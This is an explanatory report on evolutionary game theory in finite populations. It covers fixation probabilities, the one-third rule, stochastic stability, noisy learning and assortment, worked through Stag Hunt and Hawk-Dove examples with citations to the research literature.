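In a population of 20 with w = 0.01, a neutral mutant has a 5% chance of taking over. A single stag hunter's chance is about 4.4% if a share is worth 5, and 5.03% if it is worth 10. The second figure is better than neutral, but nearly 95% of such mutants still leave no lasting descendants. Raising the value of a stag further would help much more. If it were enormous, a lone stag hunter's chance under weak selection would approach one half in a population of any given size, because the mutant would only need to produce one partner before dying.

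The rule also explains the earlier result about tit-for-tat, whose threshold falls below one third once the game averages more than three rounds. Nowak and colleagues found that a single tit-for-tat player has the best prospects in a population of intermediate size. In a very small population, a player who helps a partner is helping a large share of its competitors, while in a very large one, tit-for-tat players remain rare for so long that selection almost always eliminates them.

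### Stability in a finite population

An ordinary ESS only has to resist mutants that are rare in a very large population. Hare hunting passes that test even if each hunter's share of a stag is worth 10, although selection then favours its replacement by stag hunting in any population above 11. Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition for finite populations. A resident strategy is an ESS_N if

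- a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents; and
- the mutant's fixation probability is below 1/N.

In the running Stag Hunt, under weak selection, hare hunting is an ESS_N in a population of any size. Stag hunting meets the first condition with four or more hunters, but meets both only with 12 or more. If a share of a stag is worth 10, stag hunting is an ESS_N with three or more hunters, but hare hunting is one only with ten or fewer. With more than 11 hunters, hare hunting still meets the first condition, because a lone stag hunter earns less than the hare hunters around it, but it fails the second.

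In a small population, a strategy can be an ESS without being an ESS_N, or an ESS_N without being an ESS. In the running Hawk-Dove game, all-hawk is not an ESS, but it is an ESS_N when there are only two or three animals. With three animals, a lone dove earns nothing, while each hawk fights the other hawk and takes the whole prize from the dove, for an average payoff of 0.5. In a large population, an ESS_N must resist invasion, as an ordinary ESS must, and also resist replacement.

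Bairagya and Chakraborty have since applied the ESS_N definition to their players who try each action once, because real populations are finite. With the reputation-based payoffs, this way of choosing is an ESS_N in a population of any size under weak selection.

### How long hawks and doves coexist

Selection favours both takeovers in a Hawk-Dove population of more than five. This is compatible with the stable mixture because a fixation probability doesn't measure how long a takeover takes. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* (2006), Antal and Scheuring calculated the average number of births a successful mutant needs to take over.

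A neutral mutant that takes over needs N(N − 1) births on average, or N − 1 generations if N births count as one generation. In a large Stag Hunt population, the time grows only as N ln N births, so takeovers are much quicker than under drift. They are also extremely rare, because at any fixed intensity of selection the fixation probabilities of both strategies shrink exponentially as N grows. A lineage of stag hunters that crosses the bottleneck must do so quickly and by chance, since selection removes any lineage that stays below the threshold for long.

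In the Hawk-Dove game, the time until one type disappears grows exponentially with N. Selection pulls the population back towards the mixture after every disturbance, so only an unusually long run of luck can eliminate either type. For the running example with w = 0.1, Antal and Scheuring's formulas give a few hundred generations for 100 animals and more than 10^15 generations for 1,000, so the mixture is permanent for practical purposes in a population of even moderate size.

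In any given game, a successful takeover takes the same average time for both strategies, even when one of them is far more likely to succeed. Antal and Scheuring explain this by reversing the order of events. Every sequence of births and deaths that takes a population from one hawk to all hawks has a reversed counterpart that takes it from one dove to all doves in the same number of births. The two sequences differ in probability, but by the same factor for every such pair, so the average times are equal.

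Stronger selection changes which type is likely to survive in the end. In a population of 100 with w = 0.1, the descendants of a single dove among hawks have about a 31% chance of eventually taking over. For a single hawk among doves, the chance is about 0.04%, far below the 1% expected without selection, so the result that selection favours hawks in a population of any size holds only when selection is weak. A lone hawk's descendants may easily grow to 40% of the population, the equilibrium mixture, but when chance eventually eliminates one type, it is nearly always the hawks. Hawks are the less numerous type in the mixture, and they recover less strongly when rare, since the first hawk among doves earns 2 more than they do, while the first dove among hawks earns 3 more.

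*The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas* (Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey, 2009) uses extinction times to distinguish selection from drift. It measures how many generations pass before one type disappears from a population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. This time grows as the logarithm of the population size N if selection drives the population towards uniformity, exponentially with N if selection maintains a mixture, and as a power of N if drift dominates. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperation reduces fitness by a fixed amount *s*, the change from drift to selection comes at about N = 2.5/*s*. A 1% disadvantage therefore has little effect on the survival of cooperators in a population well below 250, but eliminates them quickly in one well above it.

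### Do small populations keep the predicted mixture?

In the late 1990s, computer simulations seemed to show that evolutionary game theory fails in finite populations. Fogel, Fogel and Andrews argued in *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies* (1997) that an ESS may not explain a finite population's behaviour even when conditions closely match those of the infinite-population model. Fogel extended the simulations to weaker selection and different amounts of mixing in *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies in small populations* (1998) and reached much the same conclusion. The simulations used a Hawk-Dove game with a predicted share of 7/12 hawks, or 58.3%. Populations that started at exactly this share moved away from it, and some became all hawk.

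Ficici and Pollack, in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies* (2000), traced the most dramatic failures to a reproduction rule used in some of the simulations, in which copies of the more successful half of the population replaced the less successful half. Suppose 55% of the animals are hawks. Since this is below the equilibrium, every hawk earns more than every dove, and the top half contains only hawks. The next generation is then all hawks, as it would be in an infinite population. The replicator equation instead assumes that a small advantage in payoff produces a small advantage in offspring.

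Fogel and colleagues had also run simulations in which reproduction was proportional to fitness, and the deviations were smaller but still statistically significant. These deviations arose partly from the choice of benchmark. An animal cannot fight itself, so a hawk in a small population meets slightly fewer hawks than a dove does, which raises the equilibrium proportion of hawks. In the running game, the two types earn the same when the number of hawks is 0.4N + 1, which is 41% of a population of 100 and 50% of a population of ten.

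Ficici and Pollack removed this effect by letting each animal also play against itself, and simulated each population 100 times for 2,000 generations. The average share of hawks was 57.8% with 60 animals and 58.3% with 900. The small shortfall from the equilibrium was real, and they could predict its size. A population recovers more slowly after chance lowers the share of hawks than after chance raises it by the same amount, so it spends more time below the equilibrium. The shortfall disappeared when they used a sampling method that kept the number of offspring of each type as close as possible to its expected value.

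Ficici and Pollack make a convincing case about long-run averages, but the sceptics had a point about a single small population at a single moment. With 60 animals, the random choice of parents alone gives the share of hawks a standard deviation of more than six percentage points from one generation to the next. Counting 50% hawks in such a population would not be enough to reject the theory, and counting 58% would support it only weakly. Ficici and Pollack also acknowledged that one type must eventually disappear without mutation, and they did not claim that their simulations resembled a biological population.

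### Where the one-third rule fails

The rule assumes selection so weak that its total effect is still small when a mutant lineage takes over. Selection acts over more births in a larger population, so a value of *w* that is weak enough for 20 individuals may be too strong for 1,000. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* (2018) notes that the limit of weak selection must be taken before the limit of a large population.

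Taylor and colleagues give an example in which fitness equals payoff (w = 1). The payoffs are (2.9, 1.8, 2.2, 2), a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 2/9. Selection favours the takeover of cooperators only when N is between 10 and 76, although the one-third rule implies that it favours them in any population that is not too small. From N = 77 upwards, selection opposes either type replacing the other, because the rare type's early disadvantage accumulates over too many births for chance to overcome it usually.

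The same happens in the Stag Hunt when a share is worth 10. The threshold of 0.3 satisfies the rule, but in a population of 100 with w = 0.1, a single stag hunter has about a 0.05% chance of taking over, roughly a twentieth of the neutral chance. At any fixed intensity of selection, the bottleneck eventually becomes harder to cross as the population grows.

The rule is less sensitive to how strategies spread. It also holds in the Wright–Fisher model, where a whole generation is replaced at once. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) shows that it holds for a broad class of imitation rules. For these, the result holds if players with equal payoffs sometimes copy each other and a small difference in payoff changes the probability of copying in proportion to its size.

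Wu and colleagues construct exceptions by breaking the second condition. If the probability of copying depends on the cube of the payoff difference, small differences hardly matter, and the outcome depends on the larger differences that occur when a type is very rare or very common. In most games, one third then has no special significance. If people copy only those who earn more than they do, the first condition fails. Chance then affects only the timing of changes, not their direction, so a single stag hunter could never take over. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) also finds functions that reverse the rule, so that selection favours the mutant when the threshold is above one third.

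Another assumption is that everyone plays everyone else between births. Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca, in *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory* (2005), let only a limited number of randomly matched pairs play before each birth. In their Stag Hunt, with payoffs (6, 0, 5, 1), the usual threshold is one half. When just one pair played before each birth, stag hunters died out in populations of 100 unless almost everyone hunted stag at the start, and in populations of 1,000 from every mixed start they tested.

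When a single game determines the parent, a stag hunter reproduces only if both players hunt stag, because a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter earns nothing and the hare hunter always reproduces. The chance that the next offspring hunts stag is therefore the chance that both players do, x², which is less than the present share *x* in any mixed population. A larger population doesn't change this, because the number of games per birth stays the same. The result depends on fitness coming entirely from the game. If the animals had plenty of other food, one failed hunt would hardly affect a stag hunter's chance of reproducing, and the effect would be much weaker.

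Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations*, treat both the population size and the selection process as factors that can undermine predictions that assume an infinite population. The payoffs and the number of animals do not always determine which strategy selection favours.

### Population crashes and regrowth

A disease, a harsh winter or the founding of a new colony can leave a few individuals to start a population again. Biologists call this a population bottleneck, but the term used here is "population crash", to avoid confusion with the bottleneck between all-hare and the threshold. A crash can help stag hunters cross that bottleneck because the share of stag hunters among a few survivors may differ greatly from their share in the original population.

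Suppose that 20% of a large population hunt stag, far below the threshold of 60%, and that five random individuals found a new group. At least four of them must hunt stag for the group to start above the threshold. The probability is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0067,

or about 0.7%. With ten founders, at least seven must hunt stag, and the probability drops to about 0.09%. One crash is therefore unlikely to do much for stag hunting, but many small ones might. If the population broke up into 100 separate groups of five, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of them started above the threshold.

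A group that stays small may not become all-stag even if it starts above the threshold. With w = 0.1, a group that stays at five and starts with four stag hunters and one hare hunter becomes all-stag 78% of the time. A large population that starts at the threshold is equally likely to end at either extreme. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) gives a finite-population example with these odds.

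Drift after the crash can matter more than the choice of founders. If all the groups of five stayed at that size until one strategy had taken over, about 16% of them would become all-stag, including many that began with only one or two stag hunters. Drift alone would give 20%, the share of stag hunters in the original population, and selection at this intensity reduces that only a little. Takeover can be quick, since a neutral mutant that takes over a group of five does so in about four generations on average. If the groups grew large immediately, only about 3% would end up hunting stag: the 0.7% that started above the threshold, and roughly half of the 5% that started exactly on it, with three stag hunters. Slow regrowth thus gives groups more time to cross the threshold by chance, in either direction.

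In *Dynamical phases in growing populations*, Crosato, Philippson and colleagues (2022) simulated regrowth in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player always cooperates, always defects or plays tit-for-tat, which carries a small payoff penalty, and occasional mutations change one strategy into another. In very large populations, either nearly everyone defects or the three strategies cycle. During the cycle, tit-for-tat players displace defectors, unconditional cooperators displace tit-for-tat players because they avoid the penalty, and defectors then exploit the cooperators.

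The simulated populations grew exponentially after a crash, and random fluctuations in their composition shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the population size. Crosato and colleagues expected faster growth to make populations more likely to reach the outcome the survivors started closest to, because chance would have less time to move them away from it. This was true for only some mutation rates. At others, populations that began at the centre of the cycle were very likely to end up defecting if they grew by less than about 1% or between about 3% and 7% per unit of time, but less likely if they grew by between about 1% and 3%. Having more survivors could also make a switch to the other outcome more likely.

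Crosato and colleagues explain these reversals by comparing populations of different fixed sizes. In small populations, chance moves the mixture back and forth between the two basins of attraction. At intermediate sizes, nearly all crossings are in one direction, and in large populations almost none occur. A growing population passes through these ranges, and its growth rate determines how long it spends in each. At some growth rates, it stays in the intermediate range long enough to make a one-way crossing, which would be less likely if it grew more slowly or more quickly.

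The same sequence of ranges could arise in a Stag Hunt, which also has two basins of attraction. When a share of a stag is worth 10, for example, the threshold is 0.3, which is much closer to all-hare than to all-stag. There should therefore be population sizes at which chance can carry a group from all-hare up to the threshold, but hardly ever from all-stag down to it. But a Stag Hunt has no cycle that repeatedly carries the population towards the boundary between its basins, and Crosato and colleagues did not test whether regrowth would produce the same reversals there.

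## Which outcome lasts when strategies keep mutating

Without mutation, a small population ends up all-stag or all-hare and stays there. If individuals occasionally switch strategy, by mistake or as an experiment, neither outcome is permanent. Eventually enough hare hunters will switch at once to carry the population over the threshold, and later enough stag hunters will switch to bring it back. The starting mixture matters less as time passes, and the remaining question is how much time the population spends at each outcome.

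In 1990, the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young defined an outcome as *stochastically stable* if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the mutation rate goes to zero. Even very rare mutations can therefore determine which of two outcomes lasts when both are stable under selection alone.

### Counting the mutants

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed that which outcome lasts depends on how many mutations it takes to leave each equilibrium. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, sets out a version in which players who revise their strategy choose the best reply to what everyone else is currently doing. With 20 hunters and the payoffs from the running example, a hare hunter has 19 possible partners and gains by switching if at least 60% of them hunt stag. Since 60% of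 19 is 11.4, leaving all-hare takes 12 mutants at once. A stag hunter gains by switching if 11 or fewer of the other 19 hunt stag, so leaving all-stag takes only 8 mutants.

Both routes lead to the same state, with 12 stag hunters and 8 hare hunters. In that state, a hunter of either type would gain by switching, so the outcome depends on who revises first. If too few hunters mutate to reach it, the mutants switch back.

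Suppose that each hunter mutates with probability 0.01 per period. There are 125,970 ways to choose 12 hunters out of 20, and equally many ways to choose 8, so the chances per period are

leaving all-hare: 125,970 × 0.01^12 × 0.99^8 ≈ 1.2 × 10^−19

leaving all-stag: 125,970 × 0.01^8 × 0.99^12 ≈ 1.1 × 10^−11.

The four extra mutations make all-hare about 100 million times harder to leave than all-stag, so the population spends nearly all its time at all-hare. At a mutation rate of 0.001 the factor is about a trillion, and it grows without limit as the rate falls. Of the two states, therefore, only all-hare is stochastically stable.

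A large population leaves all-hare when a share x* of it mutates, and leaves all-stag when a share 1 − x* does. The risk-dominant outcome lasts because it has the larger basin of attraction. The size of a basin determines how hard it is to dislodge a population, though not where the population starts. If a hunter's share of a stag is worth 10, leaving all-hare takes 6 mutants out of 20 and leaving all-stag takes 14, so stag hunting lasts. Kandori and colleagues found that the payoff-dominant equilibrium lasts if both strategies have the same worst payoff. For example, if a share of a stag were worth 5 and a hare hunter got nothing when the partner hunted stag, the threshold would be 3/8 and all-stag would last.

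Young reached the same result in 1993 with a different model, which Weidenholzer summarises. Each period, one player is drawn from each of several groups, such as buyers and sellers, and plays the best reply to an incomplete sample of recent meetings. In games with two strategies, the risk-dominant convention again prevails in the long run.

In a population of 20 animals, the Hawk-Dove game has only one equilibrium, with eight hawks and twelve doves. A dove gains by turning hawk if at most seven of its 19 possible opponents are hawks. At the equilibrium, each dove faces eight hawks and each hawk faces seven, so no animal gains by switching. Revisions by a few animals at a time lead there from every other state, so this mixture of 40% hawks is the only stochastically stable outcome. If animals could only copy strategies already in use, a population of all doves would also be a resting state.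 But one mutant hawk would be enough to leave it, whereas eliminating the hawks from the mixture would take eight mutations at once.

### How long is the long run?

If a period is a day, 20 stag hunters will wait about 240 million years for eight simultaneous mutations. With 100 hunters, 40 simultaneous mutations are needed, and the chance per day falls below 10^−52. A prediction about the very long run may therefore not apply to any population that has ever existed.

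Kandori and colleagues saw this problem themselves. Their example was the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient but which has so many users that individuals experimenting independently are very unlikely to replace it within any reasonable time. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. He also showed that the wait for a switch can be much shorter when players meet only a few neighbours.

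Suppose the 20 hunters stand in a ring and each chooses the best reply to their two neighbours. A hunter with one stag-hunting and one hare-hunting neighbour faces the even split that defines risk dominance. Hare is risk-dominant under the running example's payoffs, so one hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make hare the better choice.

When one hunter in an all-stag ring mutates to hare, the outcome depends on who revises first. If the mutant does, it goes back to stag. If either neighbour does, that neighbour switches to hare, and the two adjacent hare hunters never switch back because each has the other as a neighbour. The stag hunters on either side of the pair switch next, and hare hunting spreads around the ring. If hunters revise one at a time in random order, a neighbour revises before the mutant two times out of three.

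Getting back to all-stag is much harder. A block of stag hunters shrinks from both ends, because the hunters at its edges have a hare-hunting neighbour. Stag hunting can spread only if no two hare hunters are next to each other, which takes at least ten mutants in a ring of 20. When a share of a stag is worth 10, a hunter with one neighbour of each type would earn 5 from stag and 3 from hare, so blocks of hare hunters shrink instead and all-hare becomes the harder outcome to reach.

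| 20 hunters | Share of a stag | Mutants to leave all-hare | Mutants to leave all-stag | Lasting outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | 5 | 12 | 8 | all-hare |
| Everyone meets everyone | 10 | 6 | 14 | all-stag |
| Ring, two neighbours | 5 | 10 | 1 | all-hare |
| Ring, two neighbours | 10 | 1 | 10 | all-stag |

The same outcome lasts on the ring, but it takes over much sooner. At a mutation rate of 0.01, at least one of the 20 hunters mutates in 18% of periods, so a mutant that could start a takeover appears within a few periods. One mutant is also enough in a larger ring. Weidenholzer's general rule is that if each player has *k* neighbours on either side, *k* adjacent mutants are always enough to start the spread of the risk-dominant strategy, whatever the size of the population.

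Populations may settle at the risk-dominant equilibrium without mutations. Blume found that players who only best-reply to their neighbours have a strong tendency to do so. For example, if 90% of the hunters in a large ring start with stag and are arranged at random, two hare hunters will almost certainly be side by side somewhere, and stag hunting will disappear. Under random mixing, the same starting share would be far above the threshold and stag hunting would take over.

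People behave similarly in laboratory experiments. In *Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998), subjects repeatedly played a three-player game with a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant equilibrium. Subjects in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. Later experiments, reported in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, again found less coordination on the payoff-dominant equilibrium around a circle than in closed groups. The number of neighbours did not affect players' choices in the long run.

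### Copying the lucky

Kandori and colleagues assume that each strategy's payoff is its average over all possible partners. In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) instead let each player meet one random partner per period. Players then copy whichever strategy earned more on average in the games actually played. With this change, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable even when the other equilibrium is risk-dominant.

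Miękisz explains why in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* (2004). Two stag-hunting mutants can move a population out of all-hare if they are drawn as partners. They then earn 5 each while everyone else earns 3, and if all players revise at once, the whole population copies them. Leaving all-stag is harder because most stag hunters still meet each other. In a population of 20, it takes six hare-hunting mutants, none of whom meets another. Six of the fourteen stag hunters then earn nothing, which lowers the stag average to 2.86, just below the 3 from hare. At a mutation rate of 0.01, the population has about one chance in 1,000 per period of leaving all-hare and about one in 85 million of leaving all-stag.

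The result relies on payoffs coming from a single random meeting, which lets two mutants who happen to meet outperform everyone else. If only one player revises at a time, stag hunters must have such lucky meetings repeatedly to reach the threshold. In a population of fixed size, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is still stochastically stable, because leaving all-hare takes fewer mutations than leaving all-stag. But the necessary run of lucky meetings becomes less likely as the population grows. Miękisz proved that if players revise one at a time and the mutation rate is fixed at any sufficiently low level, a large enough population mostly plays the risk-dominant strategy.

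Miękisz also found that very small populations can favour the risk-dominant strategy even if everyone revises at once. If a share of a stag is worth 3.1 and a hare is worth 3, then in any population of fewer than 32, a single hare hunter who leaves one stag hunter without a partner lowers the stag hunters' average payoff below 3. One mutation is then enough to move the population away from all-stag, while moving it away from all-hare still takes two.

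### Mutating less when things go well

Counting mutations works only if all mutations are about equally likely. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, point out that this assumption is hard to defend if mutations represent experiments, because people at the worse equilibrium have much more reason to try something else than people who earn the highest payoff in the game.

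Their example has payoffs (8, 0, 4, 6) and the same threshold of 0.6 as the running Stag Hunt. Suppose the mutation rate is ε in the states that lead to the worse equilibrium and ε^α in those that lead to the better one. In a large population, 60% of the players must mutate to leave the worse equilibrium, and 40% must mutate to leave the better one. The better equilibrium therefore lasts if 0.4α > 0.6, or α > 3/2.

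For the 20 hunters, with ε = 0.01, an exponent of 3/2 gives a mutation rate of 0.001 at all-stag. Eight mutations at that rate are about as unlikely as twelve at 0.01, so the population would divide its time roughly equally between all-stag and all-hare. If the rate at all-stag were 0.0001, all-stag would last about 100 million times as long as all-hare. But if stag hunters always mutate a tenth as often as hare hunters, the population still spends nearly all its time at all-hare as both rates go to zero, because the four extra mutations needed to leave all-hare eventually outweigh any fixed factor.

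Bergin and Lipman proved, much more generally, that by choosing how quickly the mutation rate goes to zero in each state, a modeller can make the population settle at any long-run outcome that is possible without mutations. This is a serious problem for predictions about the Stag Hunt, but not for the Hawk-Dove game under best replies, where only one such outcome exists. Predictions for the Stag Hunt are also somewhat more robust when players interact on a ring. Weidenholzer describes an argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that the number of mutations needed to start the spread of the risk-dominant strategy stays fixed, while the number needed to reverse it grows with the population. The risk-dominant outcome therefore still lasts on a large enough ring, even if one mutation in one direction is as unlikely as two in the other.

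The prediction also depends on which strategies mutants can try. Weidenholzer reports a result by Kim and Wong that adding a strategy worse than all the others can reverse the prediction. Suppose one of the 20 hunters becomes a saboteur. Any stag hunter who meets the saboteur gets −60 and any hare hunter gets −120, while the saboteur always does worse than it would by hunting. In an all-hare population, hare hunters now average −3.5, but one who switched to stag would average −3.2. The others start switching and the saboteur eventually gives up sabotage, so a single mutation is enough to establish stag hunting. A large enough ring is again more robust, because the saboteur affects only its neighbours and hare hunters further away can spread back.

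### Growing populations

All these models keep the number of players fixed. *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence* (Sandholm and Pauzner, 1997) models a growing population, such as the users of a new technology. Mutations must shift a fixed share of the population to change the equilibrium, so each switch becomes less likely as the population grows. For stag hunters with the payoffs used throughout this report, doubling the population from 20 to 40 reduces the chance per period of leaving all-stag from about 10^−11 to about 5 × 10^−22.

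If these chances fall fast enough, their sum over all future periods is finite. The population then switches only a finite number of times and plays one equilibrium forever after the last switch. Sandholm and Pauzner showed that logarithmic population growth is enough, which means adding a fixed number of players each time the elapsed time doubles. Either equilibrium can be the final one. As the mutation rate goes to zero, the probability that the population always stays at the equilibrium in whose basin it started approaches 1, and risk dominance no longer matters.

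This is a stronger objection than long waiting times, because all-hare eventually prevails in a fixed population, however long that takes, but may never prevail in a growing one. When growth is below the critical rate, the population still occasionally switches between equilibria but spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant one, even if the mutation rate stays positive. In a narrow range just below the rate that preserves history, it settles there permanently. Sandholm and Pauzner think that growth would probably not preserve history if players met only a fixed number of neighbours, because the number of mutations needed to start a takeover would no longer rise with the population.

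### When learning itself is noisy

Players who always choose the best reply immediately undo a few mutations, so many must happen together to change the outcome. *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) studies players who learn less reliably. From time to time, a player compares a recent payoff, which depends partly on luck, with a fixed aspiration. If the payoff falls short, the player copies the strategy of a randomly chosen member of the population, occasionally making a mistake. Bad luck can thus lead a player to abandon a good strategy.

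A single mutation is then enough to start an escape, because noisy learning can carry the population to the other equilibrium. Waits can be much shorter, and the long-run outcome is sometimes the payoff-dominant equilibrium where best-reply models select the risk-dominant one. The result depends on how likely a player is to abandon a strategy at each payoff, and this likelihood need not be proportional to the payoff. Even adding the same amount to every fitness can change the result, although it makes no difference under the replicator equation.

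In the Moran process, too, one mutation can be enough to move the population from one extreme to the other. If mutations are so rare that each mutant's descendants either take over or die out before the next mutation, the share of time spent at each extreme depends on the ratio of the two fixation probabilities. For 20 hunters with the running payoffs and w = 0.01, the population spends 53% of its time at all-hare and 47% at all-stag. With best replies and a mutation rate of 0.01, all-stag's share was about one part in 100 million. The Moran process also favours hare more strongly in larger populations. With 1,000 hunters, the population spends about 99% of its time at all-hare.

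Binmore and Samuelson also examined whether a population with one learning rule could be invaded by players with another. Under some conditions, the rules that resist invasion select the risk-dominant equilibrium after all. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let the amount of noise evolve directly. In their main model, two players meet repeatedly, and at each step one of them considers switching to the other strategy. If the switch would change its payoff by Δ, it switches with probability

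1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

The number β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 every decision is a coin toss, and at very high β the player almost always chooses the better reply. Players inherit β, with small mutations, and those who earn more over many rounds have more offspring.

If both players have the same β, the running Stag Hunt, scaled so that mutual stag pays 1 and mutual hare pays 0, gives these shares of time:

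| Sensitivity β | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 68% | 7% |
| 5 | 8% | 92% | 0.1% |

Sensitive players thus avoid mismatches but get stuck hunting hare. Couto and colleagues found that in some Stag Hunts where hare is risk-dominant, sensitivity first rises to a moderate level, and then the population splits into one group that becomes very sensitive and another that chooses almost at random. When a player from the second group happens to hunt stag, a sensitive partner tends to join in, so the two sometimes reach the better equilibrium with few mismatches. The split raised average payoffs. Where stag is risk-dominant, sensitivity rises indefinitely, because more sensitive players reach mutual stag more often.

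In many snowdrift games, where each driver would rather sit in the car while the other shovels, sensitivity stops rising at a finite level without any split. In one example, a lone shoveller earns only 0.1 more than it would if neither driver shovelled, so a noisy shoveller with β = 2 stops 45% of the time when it considers stopping. A more sensitive partner then starts shovelling. The noisy player seldom joins in, since that would lower its payoff by 0.5. Sensitivity in this example settles at about 5.6.

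Noise helps in this way only if a player loses less by leaving its worse position than by leaving its better one. In the Hawk-Dove game, a dove that turns hawk against a hawk loses (C − V)/2, while a hawk that turns dove against a dove loses V/2. The condition therefore holds when V > C/2, which is when hawks make up more than half of the stable mixture. It fails with V = 4 and C = 10, so Couto and colleagues' results imply that sensitivity should keep rising. They also found finite sensitivities under four other learning rules, though the games where this happened varied by rule.

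Poor learning can also help players who do not know the payoffs. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) simulates two players who start by choosing stag or hare with equal probability and then favour actions that have been rewarded. In the main comparison, hunting stag together has four times the payoff of hunting hare. Fast learners who make no mistakes end up hunting stag together in about half of the simulations, but players who learn at a tenth of that speed do so in about 90%. Among fast learners, choosing the wrong action 20% to 30% of the time also helps, but much higher error rates remove most of the gain.

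Under this learning rule, fast learners can settle on hare too early. A fast learner who hunts hare in the first round becomes 62.5% likely to hunt it in the second, whatever the partner did. Hunting stag is rewarded only if both players do it in the same round, which has a one-in-four chance in the first. For a slow learner, one hare raises the probability of hunting hare again only to 51.25%, which leaves more time to discover that stag yields more. Since a stag is worth four hares here, the threshold is 0.25 and stag is risk-dominant. Slow learning and mistakes therefore help these pairs reach the outcome that counting mutations also predicts.

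The study compares its simulations with an experiment in which 45 pairs of people played 5,186 rounds without being told the payoffs. The payoffs had the same four-to-one ratio as in the simulations. Both players hunted stag in 56% of rounds, both hunted hare in 27%, and one hunted stag while the other hunted hare in the remaining 17%. These results match the model only loosely, since simulated pairs always ended up coordinating. Unlike the simulated players, the people could also watch each other move towards the stag or the hare before committing, and the experiment did not vary how fast they learned or how often they made mistakes.

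## When partners are relatives, neighbours or chosen

Under random mixing, the first stag hunters have almost nobody to hunt with. In many real populations, individuals meet their own type more often than they would by chance, because animals live near their relatives, people copy their neighbours, and both may choose their company. The assortment, *r*, is the probability that a player meets its own type because of relatedness or sorting. With probability 1 − *r*, it meets a random member of the population.

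### How assortment changes the two games

A stag hunter now meets another stag hunter with probability r + (1 − r)x, and earns 5 when it does. A hare hunter earns 3 as before. The two do equally well when r + (1 − r)x = 0.6, which moves the threshold to

**x* = (0.6 − r)/(1 − r).**

The threshold falls from 0.5 at r = 0.2 to zero at r = 0.6. At r = 0.6, even the first few stag hunters have 60% of their meetings with each other, which removes the bottleneck. If a share of a stag is worth 10, the 0.6 in the formula becomes 0.3, and an assortment of 0.3 is enough to remove the bottleneck.

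In the Hawk-Dove game, a hawk still earns (V − Ch)/2 more than a dove against a random opponent. Against its own type it earns C/2 less, because two hawks fight while two doves share. The advantages balance when (1 − r)(V − Ch) = rC, so

**h* = V/C − r/(1 − r).**

At an assortment of r = 0.2, Hawks fall from 40% of the population to 15%, which raises the average payoff from 1.2 to 1.76. They disappear at r = 2/7, or about 0.29. That level of assortment only lowers the Stag Hunt threshold to 0.44, so a population that has always hunted hare would continue to do so.

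However, Skyrms (2007) points out in *Evolution and the social contract* that stag hunting, once established, survives a return to random mixing, so stag hunters need assortment only for a while. Hawks, by contrast, would climb back to 40% under random mixing as soon as a few reappeared. Skyrms adds that correlation can also be negative. If everyone always met the other type, every stag hunter would go hungry.

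### Contests between relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton proposed that animals evolve to behave as if they valued a relative's survival in proportion to their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Maynard Smith extended the idea to games. He added *r* times the opponent's payoff to an animal's own payoff and looked for an ESS of the new game. For hawks and doves, this method gives a hawk share of

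(V/C) × (1 − r)/(1 + r),

or 27% at r = 0.2 instead of 15%.

Alan Grafen, one of the researchers on the digger wasps, showed in 1979 that the method can fail, and Bergstrom (2000) explains the correction in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*. Maynard Smith's sum counts the help and harm an animal gives its relative, but whether hawks become more common depends on what hawks receive, and a hawk with a related opponent is unusually likely to face another hawk. Grafen's measure, later named personal fitness, therefore gives weight *r* to the payoff against an animal's own strategy and 1 − *r* to the payoff against the population's, as in the formulas above. In Bergstrom's summary, an animal following Hamilton's maxim acts as if it cared about its relative's fitness *r* times as much as its own, while one following Grafen's acts as if its relative would copy it with probability *r*.

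The two maxims agree in the cases Hamilton studied, where the benefit of receiving help doesn't depend on what the recipient does. They can disagree in a fight, since an injury happens only if both animals escalate. In the Stag Hunt, the older method gives a threshold of 0.6/(1 + r). That happens to be right at r = 0.2, but at r = 0.6 the method gives a threshold of 0.375 when there is none.

Grafen also found that the older method "amazingly happens to give the correct answer" when every animal mixes hawk and dove. The difference between pure types and animals that mix, which doesn't affect the overall rate of hawk play among unrelated animals, does affect it among relatives. A pure hawk whose relative shares its strategy is certain to get a fight, but two relatives who each play hawk a quarter of the time seldom escalate in the same contest. Relatedness therefore suppresses pure hawks much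 more strongly than it suppresses hawkish behaviour in animals that mix:

| All contests are between | r | Stag Hunt threshold | Hawk play, pure types | Hawk play, animals that mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated animals | 0 | 0.60 | 40% | 40% |
| Cousins | 1/8 | 0.54 | 26% | 31% |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | 0.47 | 7% | 24% |
| Full siblings | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0% | 13% |

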